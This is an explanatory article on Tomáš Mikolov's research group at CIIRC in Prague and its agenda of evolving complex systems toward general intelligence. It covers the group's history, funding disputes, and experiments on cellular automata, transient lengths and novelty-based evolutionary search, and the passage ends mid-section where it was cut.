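# Tomáš Mikolov's research group at CIIRC in Prague: evolving complex systems as a route to general intelligence

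## How the group began, who belonged to it and who paid for it

In April 2020 the computer scientist Tomáš Mikolov left Facebook's AI laboratory to start a research group at the Czech Institute of Informatics, Robotics and Cybernetics (CIIRC), part of the Czech Technical University in Prague. The group set out to build simple systems that would grow more complex by themselves, as life did through evolution, and hoped that general intelligence, the ability to learn and solve a wide range of new tasks, would eventually appear in them. The group also called this strong AI in its early texts. The team stayed small. Its first papers were about artificial life, the study of lifelike processes such as self-replication in artificial systems, and its later ones were mostly about language. Mikolov decided to leave the institute about five years after he arrived, which set off a public argument over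 how Czechia pays for research.

### Mikolov's work before Prague

Mikolov became known for his work on language models, which assign probabilities to the next word in a text. For decades the standard kind was the n-gram model, which counted how often each candidate word had followed the last few words in a large body of text. Words before those had no influence on the prediction. In his doctoral work at Brno University of Technology, which he finished in 2012, Mikolov replaced the counts with a neural network, a mathematical function made of many small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed curve. Training adjusts the weights slightly, example after example, to reduce the error in the output. Mikolov's networks were recurrent, which means that they take in one word at a time together with their own internal state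 from the previous step, so much earlier words can still affect the prediction.

In a 2021 interview with the IEEE Signal Processing Society, Mikolov recalled being told that nobody could train such networks. He also said that a local professor had called his ideas rubbish. When he reported a 50% cut in perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text, other scientists told him he must have a bug.

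Mikolov joined Google Brain in 2012 and led the work on word2vec, which came out the following year. Word2vec turns each word into a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. Simple arithmetic on the lists captures some analogies. For example, subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives a list whose nearest word is "queen". The first ICLR, now a leading machine-learning conference, rejected the original paper in 2013. Ten years later, CIIRC CTU reported, the word2vec work won a Test of Time award at NeurIPS, another of the field's main conferences. At Facebook, from 2014, Mikolov contributed to fastText, which builds its word vectors from shorter strings of letters and so can handle words that weren't in its training data. His main interest there, though, was the more basic question of how a machine could learn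 from communication without clear rewards or correct answers.

Mikolov said in the 2021 interview that his recurrent language models and word2vec were both simplifications of more ambitious projects that had failed. That history helps to explain why he next took on another very ambitious project, even at poor odds.

### A post at a centre for industrial robotics

Mikolov's post at CIIRC was one of three new research positions funded by RICAIP, a Czech-German centre for AI and robotics in advanced industrial production with testbeds in Prague, Brno and Saarbrücken, according to CIIRC CTU's 2020 announcement, *Internationally acclaimed expert Tomáš Mikolov coming from Facebook AI to join CIIRC*. Although RICAIP focuses on industry, he was to return to basic research and "gradually develop strong artificial intelligence" with his own team, which he expected to number around five within a year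 or two.

Mikolov explained his return home in the interview that accompanied the announcement. He had been abroad since 2010, with occasional breaks, in California, New York and Paris, and felt he had seen everything there was to see in his field. He argued that basic research mainly needs inspiration and good ideas, which people can have anywhere. He also found Prague less aggressive than New York, with much better public transport. He had considered other workplaces, but Jan Šedivý had invited him to CIIRC, and he liked the company of researchers there who had also returned from working abroad, including Josef Urban and Josef Šivic.

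He also thought the rest of the field was stuck. He had discussed strong AI with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the three best-known neural network researchers, and by his account none of them had any idea how to create it. In his view, most researchers were applying supervised learning to one new domain after another. In supervised learning, a person supplies the correct answer for every training example, such as the label "cat" or "dog" for a picture. Mikolov wanted a method that didn't require anyone to specify the answers, and he looked for it in complex systems.

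### Complex systems and the Game of Life

A complex system consists of many simple elements whose local interactions produce behaviour that nobody wrote into the rules. Emergence is the appearance of large-scale patterns in this way. Both are easiest to see in a cellular automaton, which is a grid of cells, each in one of a few states. At each step, the same rule updates every cell based only on neighbouring cells.

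The best-known example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised and which became famous in 1970. Its cells are squares on a plane, each either live or dead, and each has eight neighbours. A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive, and a dead cell with exactly three comes alive. In every other case the cell is dead at the next step.

In a horizontal row of three live cells, the two end cells have one live neighbour each, so they die. The middle cell has two, so it survives. The dead cells directly above and below the middle one each touch all three live cells, so they come alive. The row has become a column, and by the same reasoning the column turns back into a row one step later. A slightly larger figure of five live cells, the glider, reappears in the same shape after four steps, one square further along the diagonal, and keeps travelling as long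 as nothing is in its way. The rule doesn't mention movement or objects, yet an observer who wants to predict the grid soon finds it easier to talk about gliders than about cells. Enthusiasts have since used streams of gliders as signals and built working computers out of them, so a rule of three short sentences is enough, in principle, for any computation.

Mikolov hoped for systems in which artificial evolution would gradually keep adding complexity and eventually produce intelligence, without anyone building it in directly. Conway's Game of Life does not do this. From a random start, it usually changes for a while and then settles into scattered still shapes and blinking rows. The computers that exist in it were painstakingly built by people rather than emerging on their own.

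### The people

When the institute announced his arrival, Mikolov already had two students, one from France and one from Charles University in Prague. They were almost certainly Hugo Cisneros, whom he and Šivic supervised together, and Barbora Hudcová. Mikolov, Cisneros and Šivic had already presented *Evolving Structures in Complex Systems* in December 2019, four months before Mikolov took up the post.

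The new group started quickly, and CIIRC CTU's publication list for it includes three papers with Mikolov at the July 2020 artificial life conference. Cisneros was first author of one on visualizing computation in large cellular automata. Hudcová wrote another with Mikolov, on classifying complex systems by how long they take to settle down. The third, on a simple artificial chemistry, was by Germán Kruszewski, who had been writing with Mikolov on general AI since at least 2017 and seems to have been more an outside collaborator than a member. David Herel appears in 2022 as first author of a paper on novelty in evolutionary algorithms, which are search methods that keep and randomly vary the best-scoring candidates. His co-authors were Mikolov, Dominika Zogatova and Matej Kripner.

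After that the group's members moved towards different subjects. Every listed paper by Mikolov from 2023 onwards is about language, and Herel co-wrote nearly all of them. Cisneros's last listed paper, from 2023, is about adversarial attacks on text. Hudcová kept to the founding subject but stopped publishing with Mikolov after 2022. In 2025 she wrote on elementary cellular automata with Cédric Koller, and on self-replication and universal computation with Jordan Cotler and Clément Hongler. Herel also published a paper without Mikolov in 2025, on geometric reasoning in neural networks. Much of the rest of the list is by Jan Hůla, who works largely on machine learning for automated reasoning and has no listed paper with Mikolov. The list therefore makes the group look bigger and more productive than the team that worked on Mikolov's agenda.

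The group is usually called "Foundational AI", though the institute has also referred to a "Basic AI Research team". The usual name appears in a Charles University profile, ÚFAL's *Tomáš Mikolov*, and in the institute's own description, CIIRC CTU's *Foundational AI*. CIIRC CTU's *Foundational AI* describes the goal as AI that learns complex tasks with no more supervision than a typical human needs. It lists three research topics: unsupervised learning as the evolution of complex systems, diversity in evolutionary algorithms, and measures of how complexity grows. The hoped-for applications include chatbots that learn while they talk to their users, which is close to what Mikolov had wanted to do at Facebook.

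### The money

RICAIP, which gave Mikolov his post, received funding from the European Union's Horizon 2020 programme under grant 857306, awarded to a consortium of Czech and German institutes for industrial AI. In March 2021 RICAIP still described him as the holder of its tenure-track position.

In their papers, the group's members also thank Charles University, the AI&Reasoning project and POSTMAN (LL1902), a project under the Czech state's ERC CZ scheme. According to the institute, Mikolov won no significant grant in his five years there, so POSTMAN and AI&Reasoning were very probably colleagues' projects. AI&Reasoning sounds like automated reasoning, which is Urban's field. The Charles University money presumably came through Hudcová. Herel had a grant in his own name from 2023 to 2025 for work on machine learning for understanding natural language, which is listed in CTU's *13000 / 13136*.

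The group won one award for its founding idea, from GoodAI, a private Prague company whose founder, Marek Rosa, also wants to build human-level AI. GoodAI chose Mikolov's team as the first recipient in a $300,000 grant programme. According to CIIRC CTU's *GoodAI grant for Tomáš Mikolov*, artificial agents would explore virtual mazes and earn rewards for reaching new places or for behaving differently from the rest of the population. The researchers would change the mazes and the reward to find out what makes new behaviour appear. Mikolov's share must have been modest, since the $300,000 was for several research groups, and could have paid for a student or two for a while but not for a laboratory.

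### The quarrel over Czech grants

In 2020 Mikolov said that people greatly underestimate the Czech Republic. He was more critical in November 2024, when he accepted a national prize for long-term contribution. He said that funding for AI projects was still insufficient despite the country's talent, and called for systemic changes in education and in support for science, according to CIIRC CTU's *Tomáš Mikolov received the AI Award 2024 for his long-term contribution* (2024). The podcaster Čestmír Strakatý gave a similar account when introducing an interview with Mikolov that CIIRC CTU publicised. He summarised Mikolov's view as being that Europe and the Czech Republic were "tragically lagging behind", and described him as rather disappointed since coming home.

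When Mikolov decided to leave, the institute publicly supported him. In CIIRC CTU's *Background to the departure of top scientist Mikolov*, its scientific director, Vladimír Mařík, called the evaluation of Mikolov's projects "amateurish and unqualified" and said that bureaucrats who do not understand the field increasingly make the decisions. CIIRC CTU's *Question marks around Czech grants not only for AI research* adds that Šivic and Michal Pěchouček, both prominent Czech AI researchers, had similar problems.

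It is unclear how far this explains the group's small size. Šivic's and Pěchouček's experience is evidence against the idea that reviewers simply disliked Mikolov's agenda. But the complaint comes from applicants and from the institute where two of them, Mikolov and Šivic, worked, and Mařík quoted none of the reviews. The agenda was also hard for any panel to grade, and a competent reviewer could have rejected it in good faith. Mikolov had compared basic research to roulette in 2020, and said of complex systems that the search might be "something of a lottery", since nobody knew what would work or how long it would take. Judging by the 2021 interview, he would answer that the pressure to publish discourages risky projects, and that experts had been just as sure about neural networks for language. He was right about those networks, which is a reason to consider his next idea but only weak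 evidence that it will work.

### Where the group stands in late 2026

Official sources conflict on whether Mikolov has left. RICAIP's staff profile, *Tomáš Mikolov*, describes him as "currently on a leave of absence". CIIRC CTU's member list, *Foundational AI Group*, still listed him as head in May 2026, with Hudcová as the only doctoral student. However, the institute said in a statement from about 2025 that he had decided to leave. Most likely he has left, perhaps through a formal leave of absence, and nobody has updated the websites.

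On 28 October 2026 President Petr Pavel gave Mikolov the Medal of Merit for services to the state in science and technology. Sedlák reported the award for the Czech technology site Lupa.cz in *Prezident udělil české státní vyznamenání dvěma známým ajťákům*. He wrote that Mikolov was at BottleCap AI, a start-up that works on making AI models more efficient, and mentioned no post at CIIRC. The group's publication list has no paper with Mikolov later than 2024, and its last papers on cellular automata are Hudcová's from 2025.

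## The argument for evolving intelligence instead of training it

Mikolov never published a formal argument for his Prague agenda, but his interviews and the group's papers together contain the four steps of one.

1. Neural networks trained on labelled examples carry little over to new tasks. In his 2020 interview with CIIRC CTU, Mikolov said that a network may tell cats from dogs 99.9% of the time, yet its makers have to teach it again when it meets kittens and puppies. If someone changes one rule of chess or Go, he said, the algorithms "completely fall apart".
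2. Natural intelligence came from evolution, which nobody steered towards it. In a 2023 interview with TU Delft, a Dutch technical university, Mikolov concluded that AI should likewise have the chance to become more complex spontaneously.
3. Simple deterministic systems can produce new structures unprompted. His example was the Game of Life, where novel patterns appear although nobody rolls a die.
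4. So a system able to grow in complexity by itself might reach general intelligence. Cisneros, Sivic and Mikolov (2019), in *Evolving Structures in Complex Systems*, suggested that general AI might require open-ended evolution, which keeps producing new and more complex forms instead of settling down.

The last step is more a hope than a deduction. Mikolov told the IEEE Signal Processing Society that he saw evolutionary principles as "one possible path towards general AI".

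### What trained networks lacked

Mikolov (2021) listed the missing abilities in *Language Modeling and Artificial Intelligence*, a talk at the speech-processing conference Interspeech. He called for models that learn continually and without explicit supervision, generalise to new tasks from limited data, and form non-trivial long-term memories. His group was trying to build such models as complex systems.

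Much of that list goes back to his time at Facebook. *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* (Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni, 2015) proposed teaching a program called the Learner in a small text-based world. A scripted Teacher would set it tasks, such as finding an apple, and give it a reward of plus or minus one. Later tasks would build on earlier ones, so a Learner that had stored the skills of searching, picking things up and counting should be able to fetch one apple and two bananas the first time it was asked.

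This would require the Learner to have a long-term memory that held skills as well as facts. Mikolov and his co-authors guessed that the best basis was a large number of simple units working in parallel, with new units appearing as a task required them. They wrote that John von Neumann's cellular automaton, which he designed to study self-reproduction, already had many of the right properties. Mikolov's group in Prague took up this suggestion.

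The *Roadmap* also considered an alternative, a model of fixed size but "immensely large capacity", and expressed doubt that useful structure would form inside it. Today's large language models are close to that alternative, since their makers choose a very large number of weights and fix it before training. Yet these models can search the web to answer a question, find bugs and write programs from plain-language requests, all of which the *Roadmap* set as goals for its intelligent machine. It described the goal well, but much of that goal has so far been reached without models that grow.

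### Evolution and evolutionary algorithms

The usual way to evolve something on a computer is to use an evolutionary algorithm, which requires a programmer to write the function that scores the candidates. Mikolov told TU Delft that "this is not evolution, in my view", and regarded it as random optimisation. Ordinary training calculates which changes to the weights would help, while an evolutionary algorithm tries changes at random. He added that such algorithms tend to stagnate quickly.

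Others who study artificial life make a similar distinction. In the talk *How to Make Things Evolve*, Sayama (2022), one of the examiners of Cisneros's doctoral thesis, separated ordinary evolutionary computation from systems in which heredity, variation and selection have to emerge from interactions among small components. An essay published by O'Reilly also criticizes stagnation, on the grounds that most evolutionary algorithms run for perhaps a couple of days, then converge on a solution or get stuck.

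When a search fails, the score it optimizes is often the cause. In *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms*, Herel, Zogatova and colleagues (2022) noted that a search that rewards closeness to a goal can reach a dead end. On their two harder mazes, such a search failed in every run. Their remedy was still an evolutionary algorithm, but with a different reward, so the group did not always keep to Mikolov's distinction.

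His emphasis on chance also seems misplaced, since mutations in living things are largely random too. A better reason to separate evolutionary algorithms from natural evolution is that the algorithms usually score candidates by a fixed measure, whereas in nature the traits that help an organism depend on its surroundings, including other evolving organisms.

Later work has weakened the charge of stagnation. In AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary algorithm that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, a person provides a starting program and a second program that scores the results. Language models propose edits, and the system runs and scores the edited programs, then puts some of the best into the prompts for later rounds. AlphaEvolve has found new algorithms and mathematical constructions this way, presumably because a language model's edits are much better guesses than random changes. These results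 support evolution as a search method, but they do little to support evolving intelligence instead of training it, since the edits come from trained models and a person still decides what counts as success.

### Transfer to new tasks since 2020

Mikolov's claim about transfer was partly right when he made it. DeepMind's AlphaZero had learned chess, shogi and Go with one method, but it needed a separate training run for each game. Baroni, Mikolov's co-author on *Roadmap*, made the same complaint in *Searching for general models that learn compositionally*, where he wrote that a system trained on chess would have to learn checkers from scratch.

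The kitten example was weaker, because engineers were already adapting networks trained on one large collection of pictures to new categories using far fewer pictures. Mikolov's own word vectors had become popular largely because people could reuse them in other tasks.

The claim no longer holds for the best models. The closest available test with changed rules is the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. Players have to work out both the rules and the goal by trying things. People could solve every game, while the leading models scored below 1% at the launch in March 2026. A few weeks later, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* still reported only 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

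Then OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9%. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the situation and planning moves. This is very close to the ability Mikolov had found missing. R&D World reported that ARC Prize cautioned that such a score does not prove general intelligence, because the games are bounded and deterministic. The runs were also expensive, at roughly $19,000 and $26,000.

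The same model is useful for much more than games. OpenAI says it can analyse scientific data, build websites, update customer records, and install and test software. OpenAI also reports that it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well a model operates a computer.

Mikolov was right that the need for labels held neural networks back, but his forecast has held up less well. In 2020 he did not expect methods built for narrow tasks to generalise in the foreseeable future. Language models, which he had worked on as a student, largely escaped the need for labels because the next word in a text serves as the correct answer, so nobody has to add one.

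The best remaining evidence for his view concerns originality. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave models tasks from its staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two leading models scored 65% on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of employees. On research tasks, they reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts.

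That is roughly what one would expect if training mainly taught models to recombine what people had already done. However, Epoch compares models with professional researchers, a far higher standard than learning a new game, and many people would fail it too. The management professor Ethan Mollick judged the same generation of models more favourably. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he called Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" a general intelligence, a term he used for an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He still found that it fell well behind people in some important areas.

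Mikolov could also point to continual learning and long-term memory. Language models generally do not change their weights while they work. In the ARC-AGI-3 run that reached 99.9%, extra software preserved the model's reasoning between requests and condensed long histories so that it could reuse earlier work. Such notes can help a model a great deal, but they differ from the growing store of skills that the *Roadmap* described.

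### From natural evolution to an artificial one

Even if trained networks had stalled, artificial evolution would not necessarily have done better. Few people would dispute that evolution produced intelligence without a plan, or that gliders appear in the Game of Life, but it is still doubtful whether artificial evolution could produce a thinking machine.

Mikolov compared the task to building a plane, an old idea that took centuries to achieve. The comparison supports his critics' case equally well, because engineers achieved flight without using evolution.

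Evolution also took place on an enormous scale. In a 2020 report on AI timelines, the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated very roughly that animals' nervous systems performed 10^41 operations over evolutionary history. A supercomputer doing 10^18 operations a second would need about three million billion years to match that. A designed system might need far less computation, because engineers could concentrate on intelligence, which natural selection did not favour in most species. But the estimate leaves out the bodies and surroundings in which those nervous systems evolved. A cellular automaton that starts from single cells would have to produce some equivalent of these too, and nobody knows how much computation that would take.

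Evolution's success on Earth also does not show that the process is likely to succeed. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2012 that intelligent observers will always find that evolution produced intelligence on their own planet, however rarely it does so elsewhere.

Another question is whether emergent patterns adapt, meaning that variants compete and the better suited leave more descendants. According to *Combinatory Chemistry* (Kruszewski and Mikolov, 2020), units that can evolve must preserve themselves, reproduce, and tolerate some variation when they reproduce. A glider preserves its shape as it travels but does not reproduce.

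In *Emergence of Self-Reproducing Metabolisms as Recursive Algorithms in an Artificial Chemistry*, Kruszewski and Mikolov (2021) got further with an improved version of their simulated chemistry. Its molecules are expressions built from three kinds of symbol, and each kind has a simple rule for rearranging the symbols after it. They started with a million loose symbols and let the system run. One of the structures that formed, which nobody had put there, took in three copies of a six-symbol molecule, broke one down and used the other two to make a copy of itself.

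Food for the self-reproducing structures was scarce, and they died out about a fifth of the way through the run. They returned later for just two rounds of copying. The longest molecules tended to get longer, but the number of different molecules peaked early and then fell, which is a poor sign for open-ended growth. Kruszewski and Mikolov speculated that the structures might survive in a larger system, and left the emergence of evolvability to future work. The structures reproduced without anyone designing them, which is a real result, but the experiment did not show adaptation.

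### Steering a system without an objective

Even if such a system did keep growing, it would be difficult to get useful work out of it, because the agenda excludes an objective function, the formula that scores how well a system is doing.

In his doctoral thesis, *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems*, Cisneros (2022) gives two reasons for rejecting training toward an objective. First, broad objectives are hard to write down. For a walking robot, a rule such as keeping its head off the ground covers only some of the ways it can fail. Second, the route to a difficult goal often leads away from it at first, so a score for progress can penalise the right moves.

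Cisneros also acknowledged that many complex systems are hard to control, because a tiny change at the start leads to a very different outcome. When he ran one cellular automaton twice, from rows that differed in a single cell, the difference between the runs grew rapidly. This sensitivity makes the effects of intervening hard to predict. Cisneros saw some advantage in that, since an open-ended system has to produce solutions that nobody expected, but he still thought it might be useful to steer such systems towards specific targets.

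In 2019 Cisneros and colleagues hoped to guide evolution "in a direction we find useful" while "staying away from any sort of objective function", but the group did not work out how. The closest they came to a proposal was to give more computing resources to the parts of a system that scored highest on their measure of complexity. That would bring back an objective, and it would reward complexity whether or not it was useful. Cisneros seems to have seen the problem, because his thesis says that such measures should help researchers choose systems but should not become an additional objective.

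He used reservoir computing to get answers out of a system. The researcher feeds in data, lets the system run by its own rules, and fits a simple formula that translates its internal state into the desired output. This avoids redesigning the system for each task. But someone has to supply the desired outputs for the fitting, and the agenda was meant to avoid that kind of supervision.

Selective breeding also depends on an objective supplied by people. Farmers steered evolution for thousands of years without writing a formula, but they set the objective themselves by choosing the parents. The *Roadmap* had accepted this sort of control. Mikolov and colleagues wanted users to control the machine's motivation directly through rewards, and a system that evolves by its own internal rules doesn't give users that control.

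In 2015 they also called any discussion of an AI's "friendliness" premature, and expected to have years, if not decades, to discuss it later. The Prague group's publication list appears to include no paper on the safety of evolving systems. The closest is probably Cisneros's 2023 work on adversarial attacks on text.

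## Experiments on complexity and novelty in simple systems

The group's first practical problem was to find systems in which complexity might grow. There are too many candidates to inspect one by one. Two-dimensional cellular automata with three states per cell and a 3×3 neighbourhood have 3^2861 possible rules, even counting only the rules that rotating or mirroring the grid does not affect, and most of these probably produce nothing but noise. The group therefore looked for numbers that a computer could calculate for any rule and use to identify the promising ones.

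It started from a classification that the physicist Stephen Wolfram had made in the 1980s, largely by eye. Wolfram studied elementary cellular automata, which are single rows of two-state cells where each cell looks at itself and its two neighbours. Three such cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each pattern, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules. Wolfram sorted their behaviour into four classes:

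- Class 1: the row soon becomes uniform.
- Class 2: the row settles into simple repeating patterns.
- Class 3: the row stays disordered.
- Class 4: localised structures appear and interact in complicated ways.

Class 4 mattered most to the group because its structures resemble the gliders of the Game of Life. Rule 110, the best-known member of class 4, can in principle carry out any computation. The classes have no exact definition, and Cisneros notes in his thesis that researchers disagree about which elementary rules belong to class 3 and which to class 4.

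### Measuring the growth of structure

The compressed size of a file is a simple measure of its complexity, because compression programs shorten files by exploiting repetition. In their 2019 study, Cisneros and colleagues ran all 256 elementary rules for 512 steps and compressed the final row. Orderly rows shrank the most. The six rules with the longest compressed rows all belonged to the disordered class 3, because noise has no repetitions to exploit. Class 4 rules fell in the middle, where they are hard to tell from rules whose disorder spreads slowly.

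Cisneros and colleagues therefore asked how much of a system's structure lasts. They compressed an earlier state and a later state separately, then joined the two and compressed them together:

score = (compressed length of the earlier state + compressed length of the later state) / compressed length of both together

Suppose two states each compress to 100 bytes. If both contain a pattern such as a glider, the compressor can store it once and refer back to it, so the pair might take only 120 bytes. The score is then 200/120, or about 1.67. If the states share nothing, the pair takes about 200 bytes and the score is about 1.

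This score has the opposite fault to compressed length, in that it is highest for rules that leave the row unchanged or shift it sideways, since these rules preserve patterns best. Cisneros and colleagues got more interesting rules by also requiring the compressed length to grow over time. Two-dimensional grids caused another problem, because ordinary compressors read the symbols as one long line and easily miss shapes that span several rows.

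For grids, they replaced the compressor with a very small neural network that predicts a cell's state from the cells around it. They trained it on the grid at time T and recorded its loss, which is low when the network gives the correct states a high probability. Then they ran the automaton for another 5, 50 or 300 steps and measured the network's loss on the new grid without retraining. The score is the loss at time T divided by the later loss. If the loss rises only from 0.50 to 0.55, the score is 0.91, and most of the local patterns the network learned must remain. If the loss doubles to 1.00, the score is 0.50, and other patterns have largely replaced them.

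The formula implies that steady noise should also score close to 1, since a network that cannot predict the grid at either time has the same loss at both. In the experiments, however, the low-scoring rules were overwhelmingly disordered, perhaps because the network memorised a little of the particular noise it had trained on.

To test the score, Cisneros and colleagues generated 500 random three-state rules and ran each one on a grid of 256×256 cells. They labelled 46 as interesting because they could see non-trivial structures, and the other 454 as uninteresting. A classifier based on the neural score matched these labels with an accuracy of 0.953, compared with 0.913 for compressed length and 0.90 for labelling every rule uninteresting. They held back 30% of the rules for testing, or about 150, so the neural score classified only about six more rules correctly than compressed length did.

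The ranking is better evidence. With the best settings, the ten highest-scoring rules were all interesting, and the top 100 contained 41 of the 46 interesting rules, compared with about nine expected from a random order. The Game of Life also ranked in the top 1% when compared with random rules, excluding runs that froze.

Human judgement still shaped the result at almost every stage. Cisneros and colleagues chose this ratio over other combinations of the two losses partly because it agreed best with their labels. They also had to change how they sampled the rules. When they made each state equally likely for every entry of a rule, more than 99% of the rules were completely disordered. When they first chose at random what share of the entries should lead to each state, about 10% of the rules were interesting. The labels also reflect what catches a person's eye in an animation, which may have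 little to do with whether a system can evolve.

The score did work as a search tool, though. It turned up rules that emit gliders from a disordered centre, and others with cell-like structures of four to thirty cells, some of which copy themselves when they meet. Some patterns appeared less often on small grids, so Cisneros then studied much larger ones and developed three ways to shrink a large grid while keeping its visible structure. Scale and presentation can greatly affect which structures are visible. Elementary rule 18, for example, looks random at first, but filtering reveals wandering boundaries between regions.

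### Measuring how long a system takes to settle

Hudcová and Mikolov (2021), in *Classification of Discrete Dynamical Systems Based on Transients*, proposed a measure that needs no labels, which is the average length of a system's transient over all starting states. A deterministic system with a finite number of states must eventually return to a state it has already been in and then repeat the same loop. The transient is the sequence of steps before the loop.

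For example, suppose a system has four states, where A leads to B, B to C, C back to B, and D to A. B and C form the loop, so a run from either has a transient of 0. A run from A takes one step to reach the loop, and a run from D takes two. The average transient is (1 + 0 + 0 + 2)/4, or 3/4.

A real grid has far too many states for this, so they sampled random starting states until the estimate was probably within 10% of the true average. For most elementary rules this took around 400 samples. They repeated this on increasingly large grids and checked which kind of curve best fitted the growth of the average. An earlier version of the work, *Classification of Complex Systems Based on Transients* (Hudcova and Mikolov, 2020), gives the usual grid sizes as 20 to 200 cells.

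Many of the 256 elementary rules are the same rule with left and right or 0 and 1 swapped. That leaves 88 distinct ones, which fell into six groups:

| Growth of the average transient | Rules | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | 27 | Settles equally fast on a grid of any size |
| Logarithmic | 39 | Distant cells rarely affect each other |
| Linear | 8 | Information can travel any distance; includes rule 110 |
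| Exponential | 6 | Mostly disorder, with no lasting patterns |
| Affine | 4 | Fits no simple curve, but algebra can predict it |
| Fractal | 4 | Nested triangles or disorder, depending on the start |

These groups agree well with Wolfram's classes. The bounded and logarithmic rules belong to the orderly classes 1 and 2, and the exponential ones correspond roughly to class 3. Rule 110 is in the linear group, between order and chaos. The method also seems more robust than compression. When Hudcová and Mikolov repeated Hector Zenil's compression-based classification with longer runs, rule 110 and its three equivalents dropped out of the interesting cluster.

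The most convincing test used random Boolean networks, because theorists had already calculated where order gives way to chaos in them. The measure could therefore be checked against a mathematical result and not just a visual impression. In these networks, each switch turns on or off according to a random rule applied to the states of K switches. If the rule is equally likely to produce "on" and "off", the boundary lies at K = 2. Consistent with this, Hudcová and Mikolov found logarithmic growth at K = 1, linear growth at K = 2 and exponential growth at K = 4.

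They then sampled 10,000 of the symmetric three-state rules on two-dimensional grids. Growth was linear for 1.17% of them, polynomial (roughly with the square of the grid's side) for 1.03%, exponential for 72.62% and logarithmic for 18.21%. The remaining 6.97% fitted no curve well enough or took too long to compute. The complex-looking rules were mainly among the steeper linear ones and the slower polynomial ones, so the method narrows the search to about one rule in fifty, which someone still has to inspect. The Game of Life also belongs to this group, since a straight line explains about 98.4% of the variation in its average transients.

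Hudcová and Mikolov cautioned that curves that look linear on grids small enough for them to test might be logarithmic or exponential on larger ones. Rule 54 fell in the exponential group even though Wolfram may consider it capable of any computation. They suggested that its computations might be inefficient on average.

Linear growth does not guarantee complexity either. A machine that moves along a tape setting every cell to zero also takes time proportional to the tape's length, but it does nothing interesting. Of the eight elementary rules with linear growth, only 110 and 62 had transients that grew by more than one step per added cell, and they produced the most interesting pictures.

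A deterministic system on a grid of fixed size must eventually repeat itself under any rule, so it cannot produce new forms forever. At best, it can take longer to run out of them on a larger grid.

### Rewarding the agent that gets there first

The third line of work was on how to keep a population of agents exploring in mazes and games. The standard method was Novelty Search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley described in 2011. It scores each agent by how much its behaviour differs from that of others, regardless of the goal. In a maze, the score can be the average distance between the point where an agent stops and the nearest stopping points of other agents, including earlier ones kept in an archive. Researchers have to choose how to measure the difference, and a measure that suits a maze may be useless elsewhere.

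Herel and colleagues considered this a form of supervision that is absent in nature. In their alternative, Sugar Search, rewards are scattered at random through the maze, and only the first agent to reach a reward gets the point. An agent that follows the others finds no rewards left, so it does better by going somewhere else. The program does not need to keep an archive or compare agents.

Each of the 250 agents had a small recurrent network, which received the distances to nearby walls and the direction of the goal. After every generation, the best 10% survived unchanged, and the program added random noise to the weights of the rest. Herel and colleagues ran each method 50 times on each maze:

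| Maze | Search by distance to the goal | Novelty Search | Sugar Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 50 runs solved, 17.6 generations | 50 runs solved, 10.4 generations | 50 runs solved, 11.7 generations |
| Hard | 0 runs solved | 23 runs solved, 237.7 generations | 35 runs solved, 153.3 generations |
| Super-hard | 0 runs solved | 14 runs solved, 345.3 generations | 24 runs solved, 280.4 generations |

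The averages cover only successful runs. Sugar Search had a statistically significant lead on the hard maze but not on the super-hard one. Novelty Search was slightly faster on the medium maze.

When the distance to the goal was added back into the reward with equal weight, successful runs on the hard maze took 122.4 generations instead of 153.3, but only 30 runs succeeded instead of 35. Rewarding closeness to the goal evidently helps agents that are already on a good route but traps some of the others.

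Herel and colleagues also removed the agents' sensors. The blind agents still learned to reach the goal, though far more slowly. They memorised a sequence of moves, which would fail from a slightly different starting point. Solving one of these mazes therefore shows that the search was effective, but is weak evidence that the agents learned anything general.

Whether Sugar Search avoids defining novelty is also debatable. On the medium maze, it worked best with a reward on every pixel, in which case it counts the places an agent reaches before any other agent. That count is a definition of novelty, and it works well in a maze because the goal is itself a place.

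On simplified versions of seven Atari games, Sugar Search beat Novelty Search on four, tied on one and lost on two. It scored 3,580 to Novelty Search's 1,962 on Ms. Pac-Man, and 41 to 22 on Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to explore. On Space Invaders it scored 10 to Novelty Search's 14, and a search based only on points scored 43.

In the full versions of the games, the program could not easily track the player's position. Herel and colleagues therefore rewarded agents for being the first in their generation to produce a new screen, a method they called Pixel Novelty. They judged it as good as or better than evolving agents to score points, but in their own results it did worse on 8 of the 12 games.

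They also compared Pixel Novelty with two well-known reinforcement learning methods, DQN and A3C. It beat both on four games, using one sixteenth as many frames. However, agents evolved for points did even better on three of those games. The fourth was Pong, where they reported an average score of 24.3, although a normal game ends at 21. These results seem to come mostly from simple evolution, not from the reward for novelty.

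### Learning with cellular automata

Cisneros's thesis also tested whether a cellular automaton could solve useful tasks. He used reservoir computing, so training adjusted only the formula that turns the automaton's state into an answer. The ten tasks included continuing a repeating sequence, counting symbols and answering questions about short statements (for example, whether the speaker can hear James). He scored each method on how few examples it needed, with 1 as the best possible result.

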